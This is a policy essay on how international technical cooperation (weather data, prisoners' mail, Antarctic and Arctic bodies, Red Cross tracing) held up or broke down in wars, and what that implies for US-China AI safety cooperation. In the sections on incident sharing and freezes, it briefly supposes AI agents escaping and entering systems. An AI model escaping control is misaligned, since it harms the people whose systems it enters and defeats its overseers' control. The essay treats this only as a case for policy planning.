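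The meteorologists had no permanent office in 1914, and *The history of the International Meteorological Organization* (Cannegieter, 1963) describes a "sudden break of all contacts" that August. They set up a secretariat in the Netherlands in 1928, with Cannegieter as its first head. Around the end of 1939, before Germany invaded the Netherlands, the secretariat moved to Lausanne on its own initiative. It lost staff, but members kept paying their dues. The executive council could not meet, but the secretariat printed the minutes of pre-war meetings and corresponded with the organisation's president in German-occupied Oslo.

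Being in a neutral country mattered for health work too. According to an online exhibition, *World War II*, the older International Office of Public Hygiene in Paris could not function properly once Germany had occupied the city. The League's health staff in Geneva fared somewhat better. *International health work* (2011) lists epidemic reports and biological standards, the reference samples that laboratories use to measure the strength of drugs and vaccines, among the programmes that ran throughout the organisation's existence. In 1944 experts from the Allied side met in London under the League's name to set an international standard for penicillin. Time reported that by about the end of the war the staff of eleven still published a bulletin but could no longer send help to countries with epidemics.

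### What crossed the lines

Ordinary services between enemies broke off at once. *Conflict in Cooperation* (Aldebert, Henrich-Franke and colleagues, 2022) describes how telephone engineers secured a convention in the spring of 1914 for direct calls between Paris and Vienna through Germany. A few weeks later, France was at war with Germany and Austria-Hungary. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables within hours of declaring war.

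Letters to and from prisoners did get through. Swiss Post says that, working with the Red Cross, it carried several hundred million items free of charge for prisoners of war and internees over the two wars. A convention signed in Geneva in 1929 gave prisoners the right to write home regularly, though censors read the letters. Hotchner's *World War II prisoners mail from the United States* shows a letter from an Axis prisoner at a camp in Texas, written on a form supplied by the American government. Like all such mail, it went through New York for censorship.

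In the Second World War, civilians in Britain could write to relatives in enemy territory through the travel agency Thomas Cook, which used a post-office box in neutral Lisbon. The letters had to be short and deal only with personal matters.

These letters passed because governments allowed them to. The law alone protected mail much less. A 1907 Hague convention made letters found on ships at sea inviolable, but in the First World War Britain and France brought neutral ships into port and searched their mailbags there. An American protest in 1916 did not stop them.

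Weather reports became military secrets. Armies in the first war used them to plan poison gas attacks, as Inventing Europe's *Top Secret Weather* explains, and air forces in the second war depended on them for almost everything. War History Online's *Weather data was so crucial during World War II* describes how each side used espionage and secret operations to get the data its enemy no longer sent. German parties set up hidden weather stations in Greenland and on Spitsbergen, and in 1943 a submarine crew installed an automatic one on the coast of Labrador.

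Better information from the Atlantic helped Allied forecasters predict the short break in bad weather that made the Normandy landings of June 1944 possible. German forecasters had fewer reports and expected the storms to continue. Some of the most useful observations came from Blacksod Point in Ireland, which was neutral but quietly sent its reports to Britain.

### Why letters passed and weather reports did not

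In peacetime, meteorology and the post look alike. Eos' *WMO Weathered the Cold War, but Can It Survive Capitalism* quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who compares the two: "It's better for everyone if they let the mail cross the border." War affected them differently, for several reasons.

Both sides held prisoners, so a government that stopped enemy prisoners' letters could expect the same treatment for its own prisoners' letters. The benefits of sharing weather reports were less equal. Europe's weather comes mostly from the west, so the Allies could see storms approaching before Germany did, and a full exchange would have helped Germany more. Realists call this a concern about relative gains, and here each side's gain could decide battles.

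Letters are also easier to make safe than weather readings. A censor can black out a line about a troop train and send on the rest, but nobody can remove the military use from an air pressure reading without also making it useless to farmers.

Delay also matters. A mother is glad to get a letter that censors held for three months, but a weather report is almost worthless to a forecaster after a few days. By the time it is harmless to share, it no longer helps with forecasting. Cannegieter's account of the second war fits this explanation. The meteorologists who could carry on, in neutral and later in occupied countries, worked on less urgent subjects such as the earth's magnetism, solar radiation and tables of past climate. But he doesn't show that enemies exchanged even this work.

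Governments at war have a reason to hide outbreaks among their soldiers, which reveal weakness, but also a reason to share warnings, since typhus can spread to both armies. The League of Nations published a wartime summary on typhus after many requests, using recent information that its epidemic service had received. Anyone could read it, including enemies of the countries that had supplied the information. This is some evidence that countries can keep sharing health warnings after they stop sharing weather reports, though it doesn't show that governments at war reported their own outbreaks honestly.

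### The bank that went on doing business

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which governments and central banks founded in 1930 to handle German reparations, went further than the unions by continuing to serve both sides. Its board still included the heads of the German and British central banks, who voted by post because they could not meet. Its president was an American, Thomas McKittrick.

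According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers*, the German central bank sent the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) about 15 tons of gold during the Second World War. Roughly half went towards debts from the First World War and postal and railway settlements, so Germany seems to have kept paying some of its bills for international mail. But investigators later found that four tons of the gold had been looted from the central banks of occupied countries, and the BIS returned it.

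In *Gold looting by Germany was ignored*, the historian Neville Wylie puts German gold sales to the BIS much higher, at more than 428 million Swiss francs, which would be nearly 90 tons at the wartime price, much of it looted. The two estimates are too far apart to cover the same transactions. Wylie also writes that Germany used the BIS in 1939 to get control of Czech central bank assets.

The Allies did not value the bank's neutrality. At the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944, Norway, then under German occupation, proposed closing the bank and investigating its wartime business. The American government's history, *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, records that the conference dropped the investigation but recommended closing the bank as soon as possible. The same history shows that American diplomats in Switzerland used McKittrick to check reports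 about Axis gold and currency dealings, so the bank's departures from neutrality also helped the Allies.

Governments never carried out the recommendation, and the bank still operates in Basel. But it was still dealing with the consequences half a century later, when it published a guide to its records on looted gold (BIS 1998).

The telecommunications office risked its reputation less. Its 1944 membership lists include Slovakia and Croatia, both client states of Germany, and leave out Czechoslovakia. A politically awkward membership list is much easier to forgive than moving stolen property, which probably explains why nobody made a comparable effort to close the offices in Bern.

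### How quickly the work resumed

After the First World War, weather services resumed exchanging data long before meteorologists from the two sides resumed meeting. Cannegieter dates Britain's first postwar weather reports to 10 December 1918, a month after the armistice. By August 1919 the Dutch service was telegraphing aircraft observations to Berlin, where the Germans broadcast them by radio. But when the meteorologists revived their organisation that year, at meetings in London and Paris, they invited only colleagues from Allied and neutral countries. They elected a German and an Austrian to their committee in 1923.

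Telegraph links recovered more slowly than the post. The postal union held a full congress in Madrid in 1920, with Germany taking part, but by Meyer's account, talks on restoring direct telegraph connections were often very difficult and lasted until late 1924. French organisers left German engineers out of a preliminary meeting on European telephone links in 1923 and invited them the following year. Aldebert and colleagues' conclusion that both unions resumed work rapidly after both wars is fair for the post and for the offices in Bern, which had never closed, but hardly for telegraph traffic after 1918.

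The second war ended the same way for the meteorologists. They met in London in March 1946, ten months after Germany's surrender, and excluded the directors of the defeated countries on the ground that they were no longer independent. The telecommunications and postal unions held their conferences in 1947 and then became agencies of the United Nations. The new World Health Organization took over the work of the League's health body, and Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for *Interim Commission of the World Health Organization* shows epidemic reports appearing under the new organization's name from 1947.

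The meteorologists had no office in a neutral country during the first war and had one during the second, so comparing the two gives a rough test of what such an office is worth. The exchange of weather data stopped both times, and the directors took about as long to meet again: eleven months after the first war and ten after the second. But the office, in Lausanne, had looked after their money and records and had helped to prepare a treaty that they had first drafted in Berlin two months before the second war. They signed the finished version in 1947. According to *World Meteorological Organization* (1951), Gustav Swoboda, who had run the office through the war, became the first head of the new World Meteorological Organization's secretariat.

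### Functionalism after two wars

Shared practical needs did not restrain governments that had decided to fight. The telegraph union was almost fifty years old in 1914, yet its members cut each other off within days. This counts against Mitrany's theory that people who had cooperated for years would have too much to lose by stopping. The theory explains what happened afterwards much better, because the same needs brought the former enemies back to the same bodies, usually within a few years.

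Countries also had a selfish reason to keep paying for the unions during the wars. Britain and Germany each still needed common rules for exchanging telegrams with their allies and with neutral countries. Two countries at war with each other don't have this reason to fund an organisation that serves only them, because it has nothing left to do.

Technical cooperation among European engineers lasted through the Second World War, but it served whoever controlled the continent and did not make them a force for peace. In 1942 Germany set up a European Postal and Telecommunications Union with countries it occupied or was allied with. Henrich-Franke and Laborie (2018) argue that the union's working habits continued almost unbroken from before the war to after it, and that it was a first step in moving European postal and telecommunications matters away from the two worldwide unions.

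The two world wars are weak evidence of whether AI safety cooperation would survive a freeze in relations or sanctions. The exchange of weather data survived the Cold War, when the rivals were hostile but not fighting each other directly.

Methods for testing AI models have a reasonable chance of lasting as shared documents. If American and Chinese experts agreed on definitions and procedures and deposited them with an office in a neutral country, a war would not erase them. The two countries' methods might still diverge. During the Second World War, armies invented so many new weather codes that meteorologists had to overhaul the whole system in 1946. New results from tests of hacking ability are less likely to stay shared, because an enemy could use them, just as it could use weather reports from the Atlantic.

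AI incident data divides in a similar way, into urgent warnings and reports on old incidents. A warning about an escaped AI agent is as urgent as a weather report and can reveal as much to an enemy. A government at war would also gain less by explaining that an intrusion was an accident, since its enemy would be expecting attacks anyway. Most such warnings would probably stop. Those most likely to continue would resemble prisoners' mail, because both sides would be exposed to each other's stray agents and each message could be limited to what the recipient needs. A warning might give the names of the agent's files and the way to shut it down, but not the addresses of the systems it had entered. Officials would have to clear it within hours, though, while censors could hold a prisoner's letter for weeks. Reports on old incidents could wait for months and still teach researchers something,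 so a neutral office could more easily pass them on.

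## Why Antarctic cooperation continued through the Falklands War and the Arctic Council stopped in 2022

The world wars cut off almost all direct technical exchange between enemies. Smaller conflicts have had less predictable results. In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought a limited war over the Falkland Islands while their officials went on meeting about Antarctica. In 2022 seven countries stopped meeting Russia in the Arctic Council, the main forum for the far north, though none of them was at war with it. Contact continued through the more severe of these two ruptures, so something other than severity must have mattered.

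### Britain and Argentina in the same room

Argentina invaded the Falklands on 2 April 1982, five days before a new convention on Antarctic marine life came into force. The commission it created, CCAMLR, first met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 25 May to 11 June. On the opening day, Argentine aircraft sank a British destroyer and set a supply ship on fire. CCAMLR's *Rapport de la première réunion de la Commission* (1982) records that all fifteen original signatories took part, including Argentina and Britain. Argentina deposited its ratification of the convention on 28 May, while its troops were fighting the British at Goose Green.

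Argentina sent six people, three of them from its foreign ministry's "Antarctic and Malvinas Directorate" (Malvinas is the Argentine name for the Falklands). Britain's scientists included Richard Laws of the British Antarctic Survey, according to CCAMLR's list for the scientific committee. The delegates adopted rules of procedure, appointed an executive secretary and passed two years' budgets by consensus. They also agreed that the European Economic Community was a member, although it had banned imports from Argentina in April. They could not agree on a quorum or on full terms for a headquarters in Australia, but the official account of the proceedings does not mention the war.

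The countries that run Antarctica then met in Wellington to begin negotiating rules for mining there. *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a US State Department handbook, dates this special consultative meeting to 14–25 June. Argentine forces surrendered at Stanley on 14 June, but because New Zealand is more than half a day ahead of the Falklands, the meeting's opening day began before the fighting stopped. New Zealand hosted the meeting even though it had broken off diplomatic relations with Argentina in April.

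The evidence about who attended is weaker for Wellington than for Hobart. Britain was there, since its official John Heap wrote notes on a discussion among the delegations. The evidence for Argentina is indirect. A question in the British parliament (Hansard, 1982) referred to 14 countries, and 14 countries had a vote at the time, including Argentina. But the member who asked it also thought the countries had reached a preliminary agreement on oil and minerals. The minister corrected him, as they had agreed only on a framework for further talks, to resume in January 1983.

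Britain and Argentina did not restore diplomatic relations until 1990, but they kept their seats at the treaty's consultative meetings and continued to make joint decisions. The treaty countries held four regular meetings while relations were broken off, and the handbook lists both Britain and Argentina as approving all eight recommendations from the 1983 meeting and all sixteen from 1985.

The British government does not seem to have assumed that Antarctic cooperation would continue through the Falklands War. On 30 April 1982 the prime minister's office received *Antarctic Treaty*, a three-page minute by a Foreign Office lawyer on how a state of war with Argentina would affect the treaty.

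### What the Antarctic Treaty does

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it came into force in 1961. Five of its features are relevant to why Antarctic cooperation continued through the Falklands War in 1982.

- Article IV freezes claims to territory. Britain, Argentina and Chile claim overlapping parts of the continent. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, and nobody may make a new one.
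- The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may carry supplies for scientists.
- Countries with a vote may send inspectors to any station at any time.
- Binding measures need the approval of every country with a vote, so no majority could have overruled either Britain or Argentina.
- The treaty applies only south of 60° south. The Falklands and South Georgia, where the two countries fought, lie north of that line.

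The fighting stayed outside the treaty area, but only narrowly. On 20 June, while delegates were meeting in Wellington, British forces took an Argentine station on Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the treaty boundary. The boundary cannot explain why cooperation also continued at the Hobart meeting, because the marine convention reaches further north than the treaty. It covers the waters around South Georgia, which British troops had recaptured a month before that meeting.

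The freeze on claims is a better explanation, because the marine convention contains a similar clause. Under that clause, Argentine and British diplomats could discuss krill without conceding anything about who owned the islands. Without it, each government would have had to worry that attending helped the other's case.

Britain and Argentina also had a self-interested reason to keep attending Antarctic meetings. In 1982 other countries were about to write rules for fishing and mining in areas that both claimed, and either would have lost influence by staying away. A realist could say that self-interest alone explains their attendance, but it is hard to separate from the treaty's design. The frozen claims and the need for consensus helped make it safe to attend and disadvantageous to stay away.

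The timing was also lucky. The treaty countries take turns hosting meetings, and Argentina hosted two in Buenos Aires in 1981. If the war had started a year earlier, British officials would have had to negotiate in the capital of the country they were fighting.

Consensus also makes the system slow. By 2001, according to a resolution reprinted in the handbook, no recommendation adopted after 1981 had received every approval it needed. That delay had more to do with national procedures than with the war, but members have fewer reasons to walk out of a body that rarely decides anything contentious.

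### The Arctic Council's pause and partial return

The Arctic Council has eight member states: Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Six Indigenous organisations also take part as permanent participants. The governments founded the Council in 1996 through the Ottawa Declaration, which is a political statement rather than a treaty. Its remit covers the environment and sustainable development but excludes "military security". This exclusion is a simple form of delinking, but it did not prevent the Council's work from stopping in 2022.

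Russia held the rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine that February. On 3 March the other seven members announced that they would not travel to Russia for meetings and were pausing their participation in the Council altogether. Balton and Haig (2026), in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, trace what followed:

| Date | What the members allowed |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Work on projects without direct Russian participation, about 60% of the total |
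| September 2023 | Written communication among all eight in the working groups |
| From 2024 | Regular working-group meetings, but only by video |
| May 2025 | Work plans with 41 projects for 2025–2027, including the first new ones since the invasion |

Norway did most of the work to restore cooperation. It took over the chair from Russia in May 2023 after discreet talks, and carried proposals between Moscow and the other capitals. Even so, experts from all eight countries had no direct contact through the Council for about two years, and they still cannot meet in person. Balton and Haig write that the members' time zones leave only a few hours for video calls when nobody has to work at night, that connections in remote settlements often fail, and that the calls give people no chance to talk informally. Progress on projects has been uneven and often slow.

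Ministers still do not meet, and neither do the Senior Arctic Officials, the diplomats who used to gather two or three times a year to direct the working groups. The Council has survived and resumed some of its meetings, but it does only part of its job.

### The arguments in late 2026

Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, was chairing the Arctic Council on behalf of the Kingdom of Denmark when it turned 30 in September 2026 (Ophaug, 2026, *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation*). The Council's members still disagree about how much contact to allow.

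According to Balton and Haig, Western governments argue that letting Russian experts back into meetings would be a concession to Moscow and would make relations look normal while the war continues. Europe has also become more concerned with defence. De Cuyper (2026), in *The Arctic This Week Take Five*, reports that the European Union's foreign policy chief promised a new Arctic strategy with "security at its core", whereas the 2021 version put climate and environmental policy first.

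Russia says the pause was not its choice. Vladislav Maslennikov, a senior Russian foreign ministry official, told the state news agency RIA Novosti in September that the freeze was seriously damaging the Council's effectiveness and authority, and that Russia would try to restore its full work. Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026) quotes him denying that Moscow wants a substitute. By November he was warning that NATO's growing role in the Arctic could make the Council a "suitcase without a handle", a Russian expression for something useless that its owner can't bear to throw away (Sputnik, *NATO's Arctic Push Could Turn Arctic Council Into 'Suitcase Without Handle'*, 2026).

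Russia's conduct has been less cooperative than its statements. Balton and Haig note that Russia has stopped paying its share of the Council secretariat's costs. In 2025 it blocked a search-and-rescue workshop that the Netherlands had offered to host. It also left a similar regional body, the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, in 2023. But it remains a member of the Arctic Council, and a Russian official chairs one of the six working groups.

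Balton and Haig think the Western governments are being too strict. They point out that Western officials regularly meet Russian ones in person at the United Nations and its agencies. They want each working group to meet face to face at least once before Denmark's term ends in 2027, but both sides' positions make such meetings look unlikely. On 5 December Sputnik quoted Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, who said the Council was still the only forum for all eight countries but that restarting real dialogue soon was almost impossible.

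### Two comparisons from the same war

Antarctica and the Arctic differ in too many ways for the events of 1982 and 2022 alone to show why cooperation continued in one and stopped in the other. Two other bodies are useful comparisons because, like the Arctic Council, they faced Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The Antarctic institutions are the more useful comparison because their members include both Russia and Ukraine, which are at war. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) met in Hobart in late 2022. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, reports that delegates spent considerable time making statements about Ukraine and arguing over how the final report should record them. Otherwise the commission conducted most of its business as usual. The meeting was unproductive because Russia and China continued to block new marine reserves, but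 they had been doing that for years before the invasion.

The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement is closer to the Arctic Council in geography and membership. Its ten parties are Canada, China, Denmark, the European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In 2018 they promised not to start commercial fishing in the high seas around the North Pole until scientists know more about the fish there. Balton and Haig report that delegates from all ten, including Russia, have met in person every year since the agreement took effect in 2021. Balton chaired the negotiations, so he has a stake in the agreement's reputation, but the meetings are on the public record.

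The Arctic Council kept working after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, although Canada stayed away from a meeting in Moscow.

| Body and period | Founding document | Members at war with each other | Members outside the dispute | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic bodies, 1982 | Treaty | Britain and Argentina | Several | Continued in person |
| Arctic Council, 2014 | Declaration | None | None | Continued in person |
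| Arctic Council, from 2022 | Declaration | None | None | Stopped, then resumed by video |
| Antarctic bodies, from 2022 | Treaty | Russia and Ukraine | Many | Continued in person |
| Fisheries agreement, from 2022 | Treaty | None | China | Continued in person |

### Which explanations survive

Direct fighting between members is the easiest explanation to reject, because contact continued in both cases where members were at war with each other and stopped in the Arctic Council, where no members were fighting each other.

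The scale of the wars partly explains the different outcomes. The Falklands War lasted ten weeks and killed about 900 people, while Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began the largest war in Europe since 1945. The Arctic Council also kept working after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, a smaller shock, but stopped after the 2022 invasion. The Antarctic bodies and the fisheries agreement, however, kept operating after both. A larger war seems to make governments look for contacts to cut, but not to determine which ones they cut.

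Russia's chairmanship probably explains why the other seven members acted within days. Attending meetings would have meant travelling to Russia as guests of a government that had just invaded Ukraine. The chairmanship does not explain why the limits on cooperation have lasted, since Norway and then Denmark have between them held the chair for more than three years and the experts still meet only by video.

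The role of alliance pressure is harder to judge. In the Arctic Council, all the other members were on the same side, so they could act together and leave Russia with no one to meet. A Western walkout from the Antarctic bodies would have left Russia there with China, India and other countries that had not joined the sanctions. The fisheries agreement counts against this explanation, because eight of its ten parties have sanctioned Russia and still meet with it. China has only one vote, but its membership may matter more than that because the agreement protects the others from Chinese as well as Russian fishing.

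Differences in legal form match the outcomes in the table well. In all three cases that rest on a treaty, meetings continued in person, and the only body that stopped rests on a declaration. A treaty should help because it can require regular meetings and give each party a legal right to attend. Withdrawing from it is also a formal act that other countries notice. The seven Arctic governments could suspend the Council's work with a joint press statement, without breaking any legal duty.

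But the Arctic also provides the best evidence that a treaty is not enough. The Council's eight members negotiated three binding agreements, on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation. *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?* (Ophaug 2026) quotes Balton as saying that the United States and Russia led all three "at a time when the United States and Russia had problems with each other". The science agreement, signed in 2017, commits the parties to help researchers, equipment and data cross their borders. It is still in force, yet Balton and Haig describe serious gaps in the Russian data that climate scientists need. A promise to "facilitate" research leaves each government free to do very little. A declaration can also be enough if its members want to continue, since the Council kept working during the 2014 crisis without a treaty.

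What a country loses by staying away seems to explain more than legal form does, although the two are connected. A country that stops attending Antarctic meetings lets others make rules for territory and fisheries it cares about. Parties to the fisheries agreement would endanger a ban that benefits them all if they stayed away. In the Arctic Council, the seven other members could continue about 60% of the projects without Russia. They lost mainly Russian climate data and the habit of working together, and the harm has been slow and hard to see. This explanation is weakened by people's tendency to judge what leaving would lose a country after they know who left. A fair test would need an estimate made before the crisis, and nobody seems to have made one for these bodies.

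Consensus has had a more limited effect. It can keep an institution in existence through a rupture, but the institution needs other features to keep working. Ophaug's report on the Arctic Council's anniversary lists consensus among the reasons the Council survived, and Balton and Haig explain that the Council cannot formally expel Russia without Russia's consent. That protected Russia's membership but could not make anyone attend meetings.

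### What an AI body could take from this

The US-China dialogue on AI has a weaker legal basis than the Arctic Council, since it rests only on the summit texts of September 2026. A treaty would help if it set specific duties, such as a yearly meeting of technical staff and a deadline for answering a warning. A general promise to cooperate on AI safety would probably achieve no more than the Arctic science agreement has.

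Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty is the feature most worth copying. An AI agreement could state that attending a meeting or sharing a test result does not mean accepting the other side's export controls, accusations of theft or position on Taiwan. Each government could then take part without appearing to give way, as Britain and Argentina could. Such a clause requires few concessions because it leaves every dispute unchanged.

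Antarctica's demilitarisation is a poor model for AI cooperation. The signatories could ban military bases there in 1959 because few of them wanted any. The United States and China both want military AI, so an AI body would have to exclude it from its remit instead of banning it. The Arctic Council's experience suggests that keeping military matters off a body's agenda does not stop governments from halting its work in response to a war.

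Membership and hosting are easier to arrange. If the body included India, Brazil, Singapore and other countries that both rivals want to influence, a rival that walked out would leave the other to shape the rules. The chair could rotate alphabetically, as CCAMLR's does, but the secretariat should have the power to call meetings so that work can continue even if the country in the chair caused the crisis. Members would also need to agree on alternative venues in advance, since they cannot count on being as lucky with the venue as the Antarctic parties were in 1982.

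They would also have to ensure that countries lose something valuable by staying away. One way is to give full incident reports, or a say in common testing standards, only to countries that attend and contribute. Urgent warnings should still go to every country, because withholding them would endanger everyone.

Finally, the members should agree in advance how they would work during a freeze. The Arctic Council took eighteen months to allow written exchanges between all its members' experts and about two years to allow video meetings, although members had already learned to hold them during the pandemic. Climate researchers could endure that delay, with some harm to their data, but engineers trying to stop an escaped AI agent could not wait that long. A continuation rule like the one for the incident channel should therefore also cover written and video contact between technical staff.

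## How the Red Cross committee works across front lines

Britain and Argentina kept meeting about Antarctica in 1982 because both were willing to send people to the same room. Enemies who won't meet need a neutral intermediary, a state or organisation outside the conflict that both sides accept as host, messenger or record-keeper. The best-known is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private organisation founded in Geneva in 1863. In wars between states it visits prisoners, carries messages between them and their families, and tells each government which of its soldiers the enemy has captured.

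### Why governments let it in

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, entitle the committee's delegates to visit prisoners of war and talk to them without guards listening. They also give its tracing agency the job of collecting information about people in enemy hands and passing it to their own side. A government that admits the delegates can therefore say it is obeying the law, which is easier to defend at home than doing the enemy a favour.

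The committee takes no position on who is to blame for a war. According to the ICRC, its governing Assembly consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens and has 17 members from April 2026. Neither side in a foreign war has a seat, so neither can complain that the enemy controls the organisation.

Delegates also raise bad conditions privately with the authorities responsible for them, and the ICRC gives no evidence to prosecutors. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that the ICRC could stop a former interpreter from testifying about his work. The ICRC reserves the right to speak out publicly only if violations are major and repeated, its staff have witnessed them or have reliable evidence, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims.

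Law, neutrality and discretion make the delegates easier to admit, but reciprocity is usually a government's main reason for wanting them. A side that shuts the committee out risks losing news of its own captured soldiers, as with prisoners' letters in the world wars.

### How a name crosses the front line

When the First World War began, no treaty gave the committee a role with prisoners, and it had only about ten members. It opened a tracing agency in Geneva anyway and asked the warring governments for lists of the men they had captured. Clerks made a card for each prisoner and filed it with the enquiries from families. The agency received 5,000 requests a day, according to the ICRC (2005). When a prisoner matched an enquiry, the agency wrote to the family. If nothing matched, it could look up the missing man's regiment and question his comrades in prison camps.

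The ICRC's *The International Prisoners-of-War Agency* (2007) gives a total of six million cards covering two million prisoners, though the committee's 2005 account gives 4.8 million cards. The armies took about seven million prisoners, so the Geneva files were far from complete. The Danish Red Cross compiled the Russian file, while Italy and Austria-Hungary, though at war with each other, exchanged their lists directly. Delegates visited 524 camps.

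In the Second World War the agency filled in about 25 million cards and passed on some 120 million messages, according to the ICRC (2005). The committee also delivered about 90 million parcels to prisoners. In August 1940 Britain agreed to let parcels through on condition that someone checked they weren't helping the German war effort. To meet this condition, the committee sent the goods from Switzerland in sealed railway wagons, collected receipts signed by people the prisoners trusted, and had delegates make spot checks in the camps (ICRC, *El CICR y la Segunda Guerra Mundial*, 1998).

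The tracing system between Russia and Ukraine works much as it did in 1914. Each government has a national information bureau that records the enemy soldiers and civilians it has captured or found dead. The bureau sends this information to a special office in Geneva, which has about 60 staff. The office compares the names with families' enquiries and forwards the names to the other country's bureau. Letters follow the same route, but the two bureaus handle collection and delivery, so the committee can't confirm that a letter reached the prisoner. Delegates also collect messages when they visit.

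The ICRC (2026) gives these totals from March 2022 to the end of July 2026:

| Work between Russia and Ukraine | Total |
|---|---|
| People about whom the two governments sent information | Almost 23,200 |
| Letters passed between the two sides | More than 41,200 |
| Messages the Red Cross delivered itself | More than 34,300 |
| Families who received news of a missing relative | Almost 18,000 |
| People whose fate the committee was still trying to establish | More than 266,000 |

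By the end of October the committee had received over 300,000 requests to find people missing in the Ukraine conflict, according to Vedomosti's *МККК получил более 300 000 запросов о поиске пропавших в украинском конфликте* (2026). It also helps the two sides return about 1,000 bodies a month, The Standard reports.

### Prisoners on the eastern front

The system failed almost entirely between Germany and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and it refused to receive a delegate even before Germany attacked it. After the invasion in June 1941, both governments agreed to apply the convention's principles, but the committee then received only one list, of 300 Soviet prisoners.

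Germany refused to let Red Cross delegates visit Soviet prisoners until the Soviet Union let them visit German prisoners, which it never did. The other Allies would send relief only if someone could supervise its distribution, so the relief effort failed too. Each government's refusal gave the other an excuse, so reciprocity worked against the prisoners in this case.

About 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet prisoners in German hands died, or 57%, according to USHMM's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*. The death rate for British and American prisoners was 3.6%. Soviet records show about 360,000 deaths among German prisoners, but some German historians think the number was closer to a million. The last surviving German prisoners came home in 1956.

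The missing treaty explains only part of this. USHMM's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs* notes that the general law of war still protected prisoners, and that Nazi ideology determined German policy from the start. Reciprocity also protects prisoners only if their own government wants them back, and Moscow was unlikely to bargain for its captured soldiers because Stalin had declared officers who surrendered to be deserters.

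Germany also reclassified most captured Polish soldiers as "civilian workers". They lost the convention's protection, and the ICRC lost track of many of them.

### The appeal the committee did not make

Civilians had even less protection, because the 1929 convention did not cover them. In December 1939 the committee asked to visit Jews whom Germany had deported from Vienna to Poland. After Germany refused, the committee stopped raising the persecution of Jews directly and spoke only of deportees in general, according to the ICRC's own history of the Holocaust. In April 1942 the German Red Cross, which was under Nazi control, told the committee to stop asking about "non-Aryan" detainees.

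Senior members of the committee knew of the genocide by the summer of 1942. The committee drafted a public appeal about the bombing of cities, the tightening of the blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and the treatment of prisoners whom the 1929 convention did not cover. Citing research by the Swiss historian Jean-Claude Favez, Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period* reports that 21 of the 23 members supported an appeal that autumn. The committee met on 14 October and decided not to issue it.

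François Bugnion, then a senior ICRC official, gave the committee's reasons for not issuing the appeal in a 2002 speech, *Dialogue with the past*. Even the appeal's strongest supporters thought it would change nothing. Members feared losing access to prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss authorities. Philipp Etter, who belonged to both the committee and the Swiss government, helped to sway the decision. Having only Swiss members kept the warring governments off the committee but left it open to influence from the Swiss government.

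The committee kept making private approaches, mostly through delegates with no access to senior Nazis. It sent more than 122,000 parcels to concentration camps, but they did not reach the prisoners held under the harshest conditions. In June 1944 a delegate toured the Theresienstadt ghetto with an SS escort and could not speak to the Jews there. More active delegates had some success in countries allied with Germany. Friedrich Born, for example, set up about 60 homes in Budapest that sheltered 7,000 to 8,000 Jewish children.

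In *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions* (2006), the ICRC's Assembly said that the committee "did not do everything in its power" and "remained a prisoner of its traditional procedures". Bugnion thinks the timidity of its private protests was worse than its public silence, since its leaders made no high-level approach until 1944. That seems right, because a public appeal might have deprived prisoners of war of their protection, while a senior mission to Berlin would have risked much less. Discretion was also meant to preserve access, and the committee had almost none to the people in the camps.

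### What passes and what stops

Russia and Ukraine are both bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions, yet the committee has not visited prisoners of war in Russia since 2024. The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026) reports that the committee had seen more than 9,800 prisoners on both sides by the end of August, mainly in Ukraine. The committee's president discussed access with officials in Russia in July, according to the ICRC's *Russia* (2026), but visits had not resumed by late September.

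Some captives also remain outside the system. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials who say that about 1,500 people whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners of war face prosecution. If so, their case resembles that of the Polish soldiers, because letters and visits depend on a government admitting whom it has captured.

The committee can do little when a warring party refuses it access. In October 2022, critics complained that it had not reached the prison at Olenivka, where an explosion had killed Ukrainian prisoners. The committee answered that it could not enter by force, The Kyiv Independent reported.

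| War | Did a prisoner treaty give the committee a role on both sides? | What passed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | No | Lists, letters, parcels and visits | Some files were incomplete |
| Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | Yes | Lists, letters, parcels and visits | Protection for most persecuted civilians |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | No | One list of 300 names | Visits and relief |
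| Russia and Ukraine, from 2022 | Yes | Lists, letters and bodies | Visits in Russia since 2024 |

A treaty mandate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The committee did well without one in 1914, when governments on both sides wanted news of their men. In Russia it has a strong mandate, but this does not get its delegates into the prisons. Reciprocity matters more, but governments don't follow it strictly. Ukraine still admits delegates although Russia does not, perhaps partly because Ukraine depends on foreign support and wants to be seen obeying the law.

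The committee does best when each side has something the other wants, both suffer if the exchange stops, the task is narrow, and the committee is discreet. Its success also depends on what it asks for. A government can hand over a list of names without letting anyone into its prisons, which probably explains why lists and letters still pass between Russia and Ukraine even though visits to Russian prisons have stopped.

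### Could a similar body relay AI warnings?

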